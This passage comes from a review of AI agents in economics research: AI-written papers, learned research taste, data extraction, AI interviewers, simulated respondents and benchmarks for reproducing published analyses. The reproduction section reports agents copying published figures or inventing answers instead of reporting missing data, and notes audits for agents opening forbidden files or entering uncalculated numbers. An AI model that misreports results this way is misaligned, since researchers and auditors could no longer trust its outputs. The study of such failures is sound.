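| Identification | 4.41 | 3.69 | 0.81 |
| Econometric methods | 4.24 | 3.71 | 0.74 |
| Writing | 4.88 | 4.58 | 0.55 |
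| Robustness checks | 3.98 | 3.91 | 0.08 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, which puts gaps measured on different scales into the same unit. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a d of 2.23 would mean that a random human paper had a better idea score than a random AI paper about 94% of the time. A d of 0.90 would correspond to about 74%. Within execution, the AI papers matched the human ones on robustness checks, which mostly involve rerunning an analysis in standard ways, and were weakest at explaining why an effect arises.

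Li attributes 71% of the overall gap to ideas and 29% to execution. The 71% is the effect of ideas divided by the sum of the two effects, 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90). Li calls this a variance decomposition, but that would require squaring the effects first, which would give ideas 86%.

The split also depends on how noisy the two scores are. Noise spreads out the scores within each group, which lowers d even when the true gap is unchanged. Li reports that averaging the two idea models produced a larger d than either model alone for the same ideas. If the execution scores are noisier than the idea scores, the calculation exaggerates the role of ideas. The larger gap may well be in ideas, but the 71% figure is too precise.

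Only 7 of the 912 AI papers (0.8%) scored above the median human paper on both idea and execution. Only about a quarter of the human papers would pass this test if their two scores are almost uncorrelated, as they are across the whole sample. 76 AI papers (8.3%) scored above the 25th percentile of human papers on both, and 585 (64.1%) beat the lowest human score on both.

### Crowded and sparse topics

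Zampa tested whether agents write better papers on subjects that economists have already covered heavily. The measure starts by converting the abstracts of the tournament papers, along with 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000, into embeddings, so that texts on similar topics lie close together. The literature support of paper i is then:

S_i(τ) = (1/k) × Σ exp((s_ij − 1) / τ), summed over the k most similar abstracts j

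Here k is 100 and s_ij is the cosine similarity between two abstracts, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction. The bandwidth τ controls how quickly an abstract's weight shrinks as its similarity falls. At Zampa's main setting, τ = 0.10, an abstract with a similarity of 1 adds 1 to the sum, one with 0.9 adds 0.37 and one with 0.8 adds 0.14. A paper on the minimum wage would probably have many close neighbours and therefore a high score.

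Zampa rescales the score so that one unit is one standard deviation, calls the result Z, and estimates this regression:

Y_i = α + βZ_i + γAI_i + δQ_i + λM_i + ε_i

Y is the paper's tournament rating, and AI indicates whether agents wrote the paper. Q is the share of its matches played against AI papers, and M is its number of matches. Controlling for Q and M helps separate differences in quality from differences in match schedules. The coefficient β is the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in literature support. It was 35.8 Elo points across all 969 papers with match records.

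Separate regressions gave 45.0 points for AI papers (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 83.1) and 10.8 for human papers (−34.3 to 56.0). A 45-point gain would raise a paper's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 56%, and is less than a tenth of the average gap between human and AI papers. Zampa concludes that agents do better where they can follow familiar research, and that human authors show no such pattern.

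The interval for human papers includes 45, so the data can't rule out that human papers benefit just as much from a crowded topic. Zampa tested the difference between the two groups directly, and the evidence for a difference depended on the rating used. The interval for Elo ran from −35.0 to 178.1, which includes zero, while the interval for TrueSkill ran from 0.27 to 6.25, which does not.

### Weaknesses the two studies share

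Both studies compare about 900 AI papers with only 41 human papers, all from two selective journals. Their authors had presumably abandoned many other ideas, and referees had rejected many other papers. Li therefore compares fairly ordinary AI ideas with human ideas that survived a long selection process. This may help explain why the human ideas scored higher than the AI ideas here but lower in the proposals that Si and colleagues collected, where the experts' ideas had not been through such a process.

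Selection could also make the subject's effect look smaller in Zampa's results for human papers. A paper on an obscure subject probably has to be unusually good to get into the *American Economic Review*, and its quality would hide any disadvantage from the subject. Zampa suggests adding rejected and unpublished human papers to the comparison.

The other shared weakness is that models produced all the scores. Li's idea scorers had learned to predict journal prestige, so they were likely to favour papers from prestigious journals. Li adds that they were trained mainly on management research. One of them rated 30 of the 41 human papers "exceptional", although only nine came from a journal in that tier. It may still rank papers sensibly, but its probabilities should not be taken literally. It also read paragraphs from introductions that the authors wrote after seeing their results, so the question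 presented there may differ from the original idea.

Zampa's ratings come from the tournament's LLM judge, so the judge's preferences may explain part of the result. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models' reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

### Can a model learn taste?

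*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) argues that models can learn to recognise good questions. Li's idea scorers came from the same project, and Li is a co-author of the paper. The paper argues that general models judge ideas badly because nobody has trained them on the right evidence, which is the record of which journals published what. Individual referees are erratic, but thousands of their decisions form a pattern that a model can learn.

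Gong and colleagues trained small models on short research pitches labelled with one of four journal tiers, then tested them on pitches from articles published after June 2025. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model for economics reached 69.5% accuracy. In management, the one field where they also tested people, the best model reached 59.2%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6%, and 11 general models, tested in March 2026, averaged 31.1%. The experts hardly agreed about the tiers, with a kappa of 0.047 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

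This is impressive, but the task was to guess the journal tier, and the management models had trained on 4,479 labelled examples while the experts relied on their own sense of the field. The general models did much better when asked which of two pitches was published in the better journal. GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, against 84.3% for a trained version of GPT-4.1. The general models struggled with tiers partly because they gave nearly every pitch the same grade. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, put 87% of them in one tier. A system that ranks its own candidates needs to compare them more than grade them, so general models may be better at this than the 31.1% suggests.

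Gong and colleagues themselves raise the harder objection, which is that journals may favour incremental over novel work. A model trained on journals' decisions could learn the same preference and reject the unusual questions that a good economist would keep.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations instead, mostly in computer science, mathematics and physics. Their best judge model picked the more cited of two papers 82.7% of the time, barely ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. They then trained a second model to propose ideas, rewarding it whenever the judge preferred its idea to a rival one. The trained model's ideas beat those of its untrained version, but only as proposals. Si and colleagues found that a proposal's good score often drops once the idea is carried out.

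### Hypotheses that start from data

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) takes a different approach, in which an algorithm finds a pattern in behaviour and people work out what it is. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained an algorithm to predict, from a defendant's mug shot alone, whether an American judge would jail the defendant or release them before trial. The mug shots accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation, and neither race, age nor the facial traits that psychologists had studied explained most of their predictive power.

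That left an accurate prediction with no explanation. So Ludwig and Mullainathan had software alter each face to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail as much as possible while changing little else. They showed the resulting pairs of faces to people recruited online, who learned to tell which face the algorithm rated as riskier and then described the difference in words. Other people rated the original photographs for that feature, to confirm that it tracked the algorithm's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan then held the feature fixed and repeated the process to find another.

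The two features were "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", and defendants with either were more likely to go free. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced quarters. By comparison, the rates differed by 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. People who worked in the criminal justice system had not thought of either feature. Ludwig and Mullainathan leave it to later work to establish whether these features cause judges' decisions.

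This is good evidence that a machine can help find a new hypothesis, since the pattern did not come from earlier papers. But the method needs rich data on behaviour that an algorithm can predict, and people still chose the subject and named the features. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) presents ExperiGen, a system whose agents propose hypotheses and test them. It found two to four times as many statistically significant hypotheses as earlier methods, and data scientists who reviewed them judged fewer than 5% to be false discoveries. A hypothesis that is statistically significant and passes this review may still not interest anyone.

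### When finishing a paper becomes easy

Researchers also discover which ideas are weak by struggling with them. The economist Joshua Gans spent 2025 working through a list of old and new ideas with AI, as fast as possible and without the usual seminars and discussions with colleagues. He produced many working papers, including ones on waiting at airports and leaving a theatre. A few were accepted, though not by top journals, and it was referees who pointed out that some of the ideas were minor. Gans called the experiment a failure but remained enthusiastic about the tools.

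His explanation is that when a project became hard, he used to have to ask whether it was worth continuing, and with AI the question came up less often. Suppose an economist has ten ideas, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 weeks of work, and finishes only those worth at least the time they take. If each paper takes six weeks, the economist writes five, with an average value of 8 weeks. If each takes two weeks, the economist writes nine, with an average value of 6.

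In this example the five best papers still get written, so a lower average doesn't mean good work has disappeared. Gans's experience was somewhat worse, because his better papers also gained extra sections that were easy to write and not worth reading. His account covers one theorist's work over a single year, mostly with models that are now old, and the ideas were largely his own. He now sets each paper aside for at least a month, then asks again whether it was worth writing before he releases it.

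## Getting data from documents, interviews and simulated respondents

The childcare study could start from a labour survey that anyone can download, but many questions need data that nobody has put together yet. Someone has to read the laws of thirty countries to compare their childcare rules, or interview mothers to learn why some stayed at home after the subsidy began. Language models can now do both the reading and the interviewing, and some researchers also have them answer the questions in place of people.

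### Reading documents country by country

Economists often build data sets by having research assistants read laws, budgets and official reports and enter the answers in a table. Asking a chatbot the same question separately for each case is a poor substitute. A researcher who wanted the rules on regional government borrowing in 30 countries over 20 years would get 600 memos. In *Deep Research on a Loop*, Afonso, Galiani and colleagues (2026) point out that one memo might rely on a constitution and the next on a statute, which would make the answers hard to compare.

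Their method settles such matters before the search begins. One agent turns the researcher's objective into a codebook with an exact question for each variable, the permitted answers, and rules for translating a legal text into one of those answers. The agent also lists the countries and years to cover and ranks the types of source, for example constitutions above statutes and statutes above regulations. The researcher resolves any ambiguities the agent flagged, and the software then locks the design.

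A second agent applies this design to one country or country-year at a time, and may not add variables or reinterpret the rules. For every answer, it must record a word-for-word quotation, the web address or document, and the exact place in the source. If it finds nothing, it must record what it searched for, because an empty cell doesn't show whether anyone looked. Another agent can later reread the sources and judge whether each quotation supports its answer.

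Afonso and colleagues tried this on a database of tax expenditures, the revenue that governments give up through exemptions, deductions and credits. An agent running GPT-5.5 updated the entries for eight countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. It gathered 129 sources and 136 evidence records, and the run would have cost about $21 at the model's list price.

The agent filled in all 181 answers about laws, institutions and reporting, but only 16 of the 48 estimates of lost revenue. Afonso and colleagues attribute most of the missing estimates to a rule in their codebook, which required all of a country's figures to come from the same report and year so that the estimates would be comparable. Many reports in the region give separate figures for value-added tax and income tax but combine the smaller taxes. Rather than mix figures from different reports, the agent recorded those estimates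 as missing, as a careful research assistant might well have done.

The agent had to calculate one figure itself because Argentina's report left out the total revenue lost through value-added tax. It added two rows of the table, 10.63 trillion and 1.31 trillion pesos, to get 11.94 trillion, or 1.38% of GDP, and explained this in a note. The sum is reasonable, but it would be wrong if the two rows overlapped.

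The most important omission is the verification stage, which Afonso and colleagues planned but did not run. They also didn't compare the results with the published database. We therefore know that the agent found something to enter in every cell, but not whether the 181 completed answers are correct. The run also produced 197 filled cells from only 136 evidence records, so some records must support several answers. Afonso and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which the best agent found 46.9% of the economic figures it looked for on official and other authoritative websites, while human experts found 93.3%. Agents have improved since then, but skipping verification would still be unwise.

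Researchers can also get data from old documents, because models can read scans and handwriting that earlier software could not. *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a project in which a language model cut serious errors in reading tables of vehicle registrations in American counties from about 40% to under 1%. Ferrara also measured how American newspapers wrote about Chinese immigrants around the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882. Sending all 524,458 newspaper pages to a leading model would have cost too much, so Ferrara first selected the 11,011 that mentioned Chinese people. The model's output showed that hostility rose in the weeks before the act and fell after it passed.

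### When labels are wrong

Deciding whether a text is hostile takes more judgement than copying a registration figure, and different models can judge it differently. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, had five GPT models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts for each model. They estimated how the labels related to the company's later stock returns. The size of the relationship, and sometimes its direction, depended on which model and prompt they used. The same thing happened when they had models label 10,000 bills in the US Congress by topic.

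A high accuracy rate does not rule this out, because the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Suppose that 20% of each party's bills are about health. If a model overstates this share by 5 points for both parties, a researcher who compares them still correctly finds no difference. But if the model overstates only the Democrats' share, perhaps because their bills use the word "care" more often, the researcher finds a 5-point gap that doesn't exist, and labelling more bills would only make that gap look more certain.

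Ludwig and colleagues express this as a formula for regressions in which the label is the outcome:

estimated coefficient = true coefficient + coefficient from regressing the label errors on the same variables

In the example, 5 = 0 + 5. The researcher can't calculate the last term without knowing the errors, so people have to read some of the texts. Suppose a model has labelled 5,000 bills, and people then read a random 250 of them:

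| | Health bills, by the model's labels | Health bills, by people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 bills | 30% | Unknown |
| The 250 bills that people read | 31% | 26% |

In the checked sample, the model overstates the share by 31 − 26 = 5 points. The corrected share for all the bills is therefore 30 − 5 = 25%. This is slightly lower than the 26% that people found because the 250 checked bills happened to include a slightly higher share that the model labels as health than the other 4,750 did.

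The model's labels are still useful after the correction. The 250 human labels alone would give a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If the model and the readers disagree on 9% of the bills, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, and people would have to read roughly 500 bills to match that without the model. Ludwig and colleagues simulated the procedure on bills that trained readers had already labelled. With 250 human labels for every 5,000 bills, the correction removed nearly all the bias, and the corrected estimates were always more precise than those from the human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 labels.

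The texts checked must be a random sample, since checking only the easy ones would hide the errors. The researcher must also accept the readers' judgement as the truth, which is reasonable for the topic of a bill but harder to defend for hostility, where two careful readers may disagree. The same kind of check would suit the tax data, where a person could verify a few dozen randomly chosen answers out of the 181 in a day or two.

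### AI as the interviewer

A survey can reach thousands of people, but only with questions written in advance. An interviewer can follow up on answers. If a mother mentions that she "looked into" a childcare subsidy, the interviewer can ask what happened and learn about a waiting list that no survey question covered. Interviews are expensive, so most studies that use them are small. AI interviewers could remove that limit if they get equally good answers.

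The largest experiment comes from recruitment rather than research. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, which would mean 112 offers per 1,000 applicants if human interviews led to 100. The people hired were no less productive. The transcripts suggest that offers were more likely because the AI covered the relevant topics more consistently while still responding to what each applicant said.

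The AI interviews also had drawbacks. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical glitches disrupted about 7% of them, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes. The experiment was large but narrow. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the main comparison covers 53,660 applications to one provider, in one labour market and for one family of jobs.

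A job interview at least has an outcome that researchers can observe. With a research interview, they seldom find out whether the answers were true, so they usually judge the transcript. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, had sociology PhD students grade transcripts of four kinds of interview on topics such as housing, careers and climate change. The graders did not know which kind they were reading. They gave each transcript two grades out of 5, where 3 meant an average human expert:

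| Interviewer | Compared with experts in a text chat | Compared with experts face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, by text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, by text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the differences between AI voice interviews and face-to-face ones could be due to chance. The graders also read transcripts rather than listening to recordings, so they could not judge whether an interviewer had put people at ease. The low grades for human interviewers in text chats suggest that the format matters a lot, so comparing AI with human interviewers in text chats probably favors the AI.

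Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues made that comparison in *Can AI interview?* (2026; early version July 2025). They randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with a person or an AI about times when they had needed academic help. The AI was a 7-billion-parameter model, much weaker than the leading models, and ran on the researchers' own machines. It took about 3 seconds to produce each question, while the human interviewers took 39.

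This speed explains most of the results. The AI got answers to 31 questions per interview, against 14 for the human interviewers, and collected 65% more text in total. Individual answers were shorter with the AI (112 characters against 150), but this difference could be due to chance. The AI interviews averaged 3.6 on a five-point scale for how specific the answers were, and the human ones averaged 3.8. Guven and colleagues note that their sample is too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points, which would be large enough to matter. *AI Conversational Interviewing*, an earlier small experiment with students, also found that the two kinds of interview produced data of similar quality.

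Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 with a human interviewer skipped any. They may have felt less rude skipping the AI's questions, or they may have tired of the follow-up questions, since seven of the AI interviews reached the maximum of 44. Guven and colleagues excluded the AI interviews from the first day, when the system repeated questions and in one case produced long passages unrelated to the interview, so their results describe the system after they had repaired it.

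For many economists, the realistic alternative to an AI interview is an empty text box at the end of a survey. When Geiecke and Jaravel asked Americans what made their lives meaningful, people wrote 142% more words to the AI interviewer than in text boxes. They mentioned pets about as often as religion, which a researcher writing a list of possible answers might not have expected. There is also some evidence that such answers predict behavior. Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland in which what people told an AI interviewer about the stock market predicted their choices eight months later.

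### Simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer as a participant would. In the simplest version, researchers describe an invented person in the prompt, such as a 34-year-old nurse with two small children, and then ask a survey question. A digital twin imitates a particular real person, so the prompt includes that person's earlier answers or an interview transcript. Researchers can also train a model further on real people's answers. To run an experiment, they show a random half of the simulated people extra information, say about a childcare subsidy, and compare the two halves' answers.

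Benjamin Manning, Kehang Zhu and John Horton automated this whole process in their 2024 working paper *Automated Social Science*. Their system starts from a social situation, such as two people bargaining over a mug, and proposes what might affect the result, such as the buyer's budget or the seller's attachment to the mug. It writes these hypotheses as a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify which variables affect which others. The equations also determine the experiment. The system creates agents with different budgets and attachments, lets them bargain, and estimates each effect from the results.

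Manning, Zhu and Horton found that a model could usually predict the direction of these effects without running the simulation, but not their size. The simulations therefore produced information that the researchers could not get just by asking the model. But the simulations did not show whether real people would bargain in the same way, and the answer to that depends on what the researcher wants to predict.

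Digital twins are not very good at predicting what a particular person will say. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their twins in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. Although each twin had the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, the average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was about 0.2. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported a more encouraging result with agents built from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The agents matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

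The matching score and the correlation measure different things. Suppose 80% of people agree with a statement. A twin that always agrees will be right 80% of the time, but its answers won't correlate with people's real answers, because it gives the same answer for everyone. A high matching score can therefore come partly from predicting the majority answer.

The results for average treatment effects are much better. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 American participants and had GPT-4 simulate the answers. In the 2024 version of their paper, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*.

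One reason models can predict the result of an experiment but not its participants' responses is that a treatment effect is a difference between two averages. An error that is the same in both groups cancels out, as it did with the health bills when the model overstated both parties' shares. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size. If every prediction were exactly twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. A simulation may therefore be useful for choosing which five of twenty messages to test on real people, but poor at estimating how many people each message would persuade.

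### Objections to simulated people

A common objection to simulated people is that they are too alike. In one of the digital twin studies, the twins' average scores were close to those of the real participants but consistently varied less. This can mislead a researcher even when the averages are right. Suppose a message raises a score by 2 points, and the standard deviation is 10 among real people but 5 among their twins. The effect is then 0.2 standard deviations for real people and 0.4 for twins. Because the sample size an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of this number, a researcher who planned the study with twins would recruit only a quarter of the people required.

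Realistic answers are also weak evidence that a simulation can estimate effects. Suppose 50% of real mothers say they would look for work, rising to 56% after they read about the subsidy. A simulation that gives 51% and 52% is within 4 points of the real figure both times, and its answers may look natural, but it puts the effect at 1 percentage point instead of 6. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, a paper from April 2026, makes this objection in its title.

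A model may also be remembering rather than predicting. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of bills in Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore anything after the bill's date, it still completed 330. A model that has read an experiment's published results could similarly reproduce them without any understanding of how people behave. Hewitt and colleagues have good evidence against this, at least for their own data. For the studies that were unpublished and could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90, slightly higher than for the full set.

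That reply does not cover situations with little precedent, such as a kind of subsidy that no country has tried. An unpublished survey experiment, by contrast, may still resemble hundreds of published ones. Models can also produce false positives. Ludwig and colleagues cite a replication of psychology experiments in which simulated participants produced more of them than human participants did.

Averages can also hide errors about particular groups. Ludwig and colleagues cite studies in which language models failed to reproduce people's answers to opinion polls. In the digital twin studies, the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Lower accuracy for people with low incomes would be a serious problem for the childcare study, because the mothers whose decisions depend most on a subsidy probably have low incomes.

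Ludwig and colleagues suggest treating simulated answers like any other machine labels, by collecting some real answers and using them to correct the simulated ones. The correction works however bad the model is, but how many real answers it saves depends on how closely the simulated answers follow the real ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the twins can account for at most 0.2² = 4% of the variation in people's answers. Even with the best possible weight on the twins' answers, 100 real participants with twins then give about as much precision as 104 without them. With a correlation of 0.7, they would give as much as about 196.

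*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) applies a similar idea to experiments on real people. A model predicts each participant's outcome, and the researcher compares how far the treated and untreated participants ended up from their predictions. Because treatment is assigned at random, the predictions are equally good or bad in both groups on average, so bad predictions do not bias the estimate. This use of a model is more modest than replacing the participants, but much easier to defend. In three case studies, the model's predictions contained useful information about the outcomes.

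### Data that no agent can fetch

Afonso and colleagues restrict their method to public sources because their agent cannot open proprietary databases, interview people or run experiments. AI interviewers partly overcome the limit on interviewing, although someone still has to find people and persuade them to talk. The limits on proprietary data and experiments are harder to overcome.

Much of the best data in economics is confidential, including tax returns, medical records and company accounts. Even partial restrictions can make data less useful. Ferrara tested whether models could find the same men in the American censuses of 1900 and 1910, but the licence did not allow the models to see names. Using everything else in the records, the models matched between 43% and 62% of the men. An existing set of links, the Census Tree, agreed with the reference matches 93% of the time. The best results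 came from agents running ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a stronger model might close some of this gap. Permission to use the names would probably close more of it.

Some rules allow software to read the data but restrict where the data can go. Guven and colleagues ran a small model on their own machines, partly to avoid sending students' answers to an outside company. A statistical office could do the same with tax records, but it would still want a named person to apply for access, explain the purpose and take responsibility for any leak.

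Fieldwork has become more valuable because people who take part in online studies increasingly use AI to write their answers. An AI interviewer that recruits its participants online may end up interviewing another AI. For this reason, Guven and colleagues recruited their students on campus and had them sit in a room next to the interviewers. A researcher who visits a village or a nursery can at least be sure that the respondents are real people.

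Some data also takes years to collect. An agent could design an experiment to test a childcare subsidy in an afternoon, but a government would have to agree to offer the subsidy to only some families, and mothers would need time to find jobs. Finding out whether the children earned more at age 30 would take about three decades. A simulation could estimate their earnings immediately, but nobody could check the estimate until the children had grown up.

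## Reproducing published analyses

An agent's original analysis is hard to grade because nobody knows the right answer, but a published study supplies one. If an agent gets the replication package for the childcare study, we can check whether it gets the 3 again. Reproduction is therefore the firmest test so far of whether agents can carry out an analysis. In the easiest version, the agent gets the original code. In a harder one, it has to write the code itself, and in the hardest, it has to go beyond the original analysis.

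### Running the authors' code

Somebody else's code may not run as supplied. The script for the childcare study, for example, might look for its data in a folder that exists only on the economist's laptop, or use a command that newer software no longer supports. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SocSci-Repro-Bench from replication packages. It covers 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, but none in economics. They ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only the results that matched the published ones every time.

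From these results they wrote 221 tasks, such as reporting a coefficient to three decimal places or naming the largest effect in a figure. Ten of the tasks were impossible because the package lacked the necessary data, and the correct answer was "No Data". Alizadeh and colleagues removed titles, authors' names and result files from the packages, and they blocked web searches. They then tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.3-Codex. Newer models have since replaced both. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over three runs:

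| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 93.4 | 62.1 |
| All tasks, when the agent could also read the paper | 94.5 | 65.4 |
| Whole papers | 78.0 | 35.8 |
| Whole papers, when the agent could also read the paper | 80.4 | 41.4 |
| Impossible tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Impossible tasks, when the agent could also read the paper | 63.3 | 90.0 |

A paper counts as correct only if the agent gets every task right. Papers have about four tasks each, so if errors fell at random, Claude Code's 93.4% success rate per task would make about 76% of papers correct, close to the actual 78%. The same calculation for Codex gives 14%, well below its actual 35.8%, so its errors must have been concentrated in certain papers. One reason is that Codex often could not get a package to run, while Claude Code ran them all. The causes included missing R libraries and file paths that existed only on the author's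 machine. Codex had extra instructions for dealing with such problems but still gave no answer to 17.8% of tasks.

Access to the paper improved results slightly overall but made them noticeably worse on the impossible tasks. Claude Code got 11 of its 30 attempts at these tasks wrong. Agents that could read the published results tended to copy the number from the paper instead of reporting that the data were missing, and a prompt that encouraged them to match the paper also led to invented answers. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a precise error rate, but a journal that wants to use agents as auditors should still worry about this, since an audit ought to catch missing data.

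Because the benchmark includes only results that reproduce, it can't show how much of the literature does. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) addressed that question with a sample of 384 quantitative papers published between 2010 and 2025 in three leading political science journals. In its workflow, Claude directs the work and interprets error messages, while fixed programs do all the calculations. The software runs each paper's complete code, records every regression, and compares the results with every coefficient in the regression tables. A paper is "fully reproducible" only if every coefficient in the main text matches to the last published decimal.

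Of the 384 papers, 109 had no replication package and 24 relied on restricted data. The workflow fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251 (94.4%), usually in under ten minutes. In a study of polling stations and vote buying in Colombia, for example, it matched 31 of 35 coefficients in less than four minutes. The other four required survey data missing from the public package.

Xu and Yang developed the workflow by adding a rule whenever a type of failure recurred, so the 94.4% doesn't measure how well an agent handles an unfamiliar package on its first attempt. They also matched only the estimates, not their standard errors, so a paper could pass even if it overstated the certainty of its results. Their main finding is about the journals' transparency rules rather than AI. After weighting the sample to represent all the papers in these journals, they estimate that 29.6% were fully reproducible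 before the rules were adopted and 79.8% afterwards. Most failures occurred because researchers had not posted their files.

### ChatGPT in 2024

A randomised experiment on the same kind of task produced a much lower figure. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published article, find coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT however they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead:

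| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The events took place between February and November 2024, and the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than the models in the 2026 studies. The best agent of 2024 used GPT-4o and scored 19% on the hardest tier of CORE-Bench, an earlier benchmark, according to Alizadeh and colleagues. The same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, scored 51.1%.

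The rules of the experiment also held the AI-led teams back. Team members could not read the article or look at the code or data, so they had to upload everything to ChatGPT. ChatGPT could run Python, but the original analyses were in R or Stata, a commercial statistics program. If ChatGPT failed to run an analysis, the team could run only ChatGPT's code on its own computer. Team members then had to send every error message back to ChatGPT and were not supposed to examine the problem themselves. A coding agent, by contrast, reads the message, changes the script and tries again within seconds. Participants later described long debugging loops and files too long for the model to process at once.

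The 37% is therefore the result for a chatbot that relied on people to relay material to and from it, and Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues call it a likely lower bound. It can't be compared directly with Claude Code's 78% of whole papers, because the articles and the scoring were different.

The result for the AI-assisted teams may hold up better as models improve. These teams were free to ignore ChatGPT, yet they found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. The counts varied a lot between teams, but the difference is statistically significant. Perhaps people search less carefully when they have an assistant, and a better model would not necessarily fix that.

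### Writing the code from the description

A paper should describe its methods well enough for a reader to repeat them. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could repeat the methods of 48 economics and political science papers from their descriptions. Human researchers had already reproduced all 48 papers using the original code.

The hard part was hiding the published results, because agents that could see them in early trials often copied them. Kohler and colleagues therefore had a language model describe each paper's methods without any results or conclusions. They also emptied every cell in the results tables, leaving only the labels. The agent received the description, the blank tables and the data, and had to write a Python program to fill in each table. For the childcare study, the agent would learn which regions and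 years the economist compared and see an empty cell labelled "effect of the subsidy". Two audits then checked whether agents had opened forbidden files or typed in numbers they had not calculated.

Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. The three best gave the correct sign for 85% to 91% of the coefficients they produced, while guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. The best combination was GPT-5.4 with the open-source scaffold OpenCode. More than 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones.

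This is a generous standard. If the childcare estimate of 3 had a standard error of 1, anything from about 1 to 5 would pass, including the true effect of 1 in the version with the car plant. On the stricter test of an exact match after rounding, the strongest agents matched a little over 40% of coefficients. These figures leave out coefficients that an agent failed to produce. GPT-5.4 with OpenCode produced 86% of the coefficients it was supposed to estimate and gave the correct sign for 91% of those, or about 78% of the total (0.86 × 0.91).

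The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5.4 got only 75% of signs right with a different scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode ran for longer, made more than twice as many tool calls as the other setups and cost more, so part of its lead may come from using more computing power on each paper.

Results also varied between runs. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex each attempt 20 papers three times. Estimates of the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 standard errors between two runs in 25% to 32% of comparisons. Overall table grades were much more stable, so one run gives a fair idea of how well an agent handles a table but is weak evidence about any particular estimate.

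To find out why agents failed, Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the agents' code with the original and trace each discrepancy to its source. The most common source was papers that described their methods incompletely or in a way that contradicted the original code, followed by mistakes by the agents. The rest came mainly from missing data and errors in the extracted descriptions.

This ranking is uncertain. When people checked a sample, they agreed that 49 of 53 discrepancies were meaningful, but they confirmed the assigned source for only 33 of those 49 and were unsure about 10 more. Using Claude instead of GPT-5.4 to assign the sources also changed the share of discrepancies attributed to agents.

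Dividing the blame for errors between agents and papers is also a problem, because the same incomplete description can cause an error for one agent and not another. One paper did not explain that its data recorded Democrats as party 200. Claude Code assumed they were party 100, while OpenCode with GPT-5.4 guessed correctly. Papers will therefore seem better written when a better agent reproduces them.

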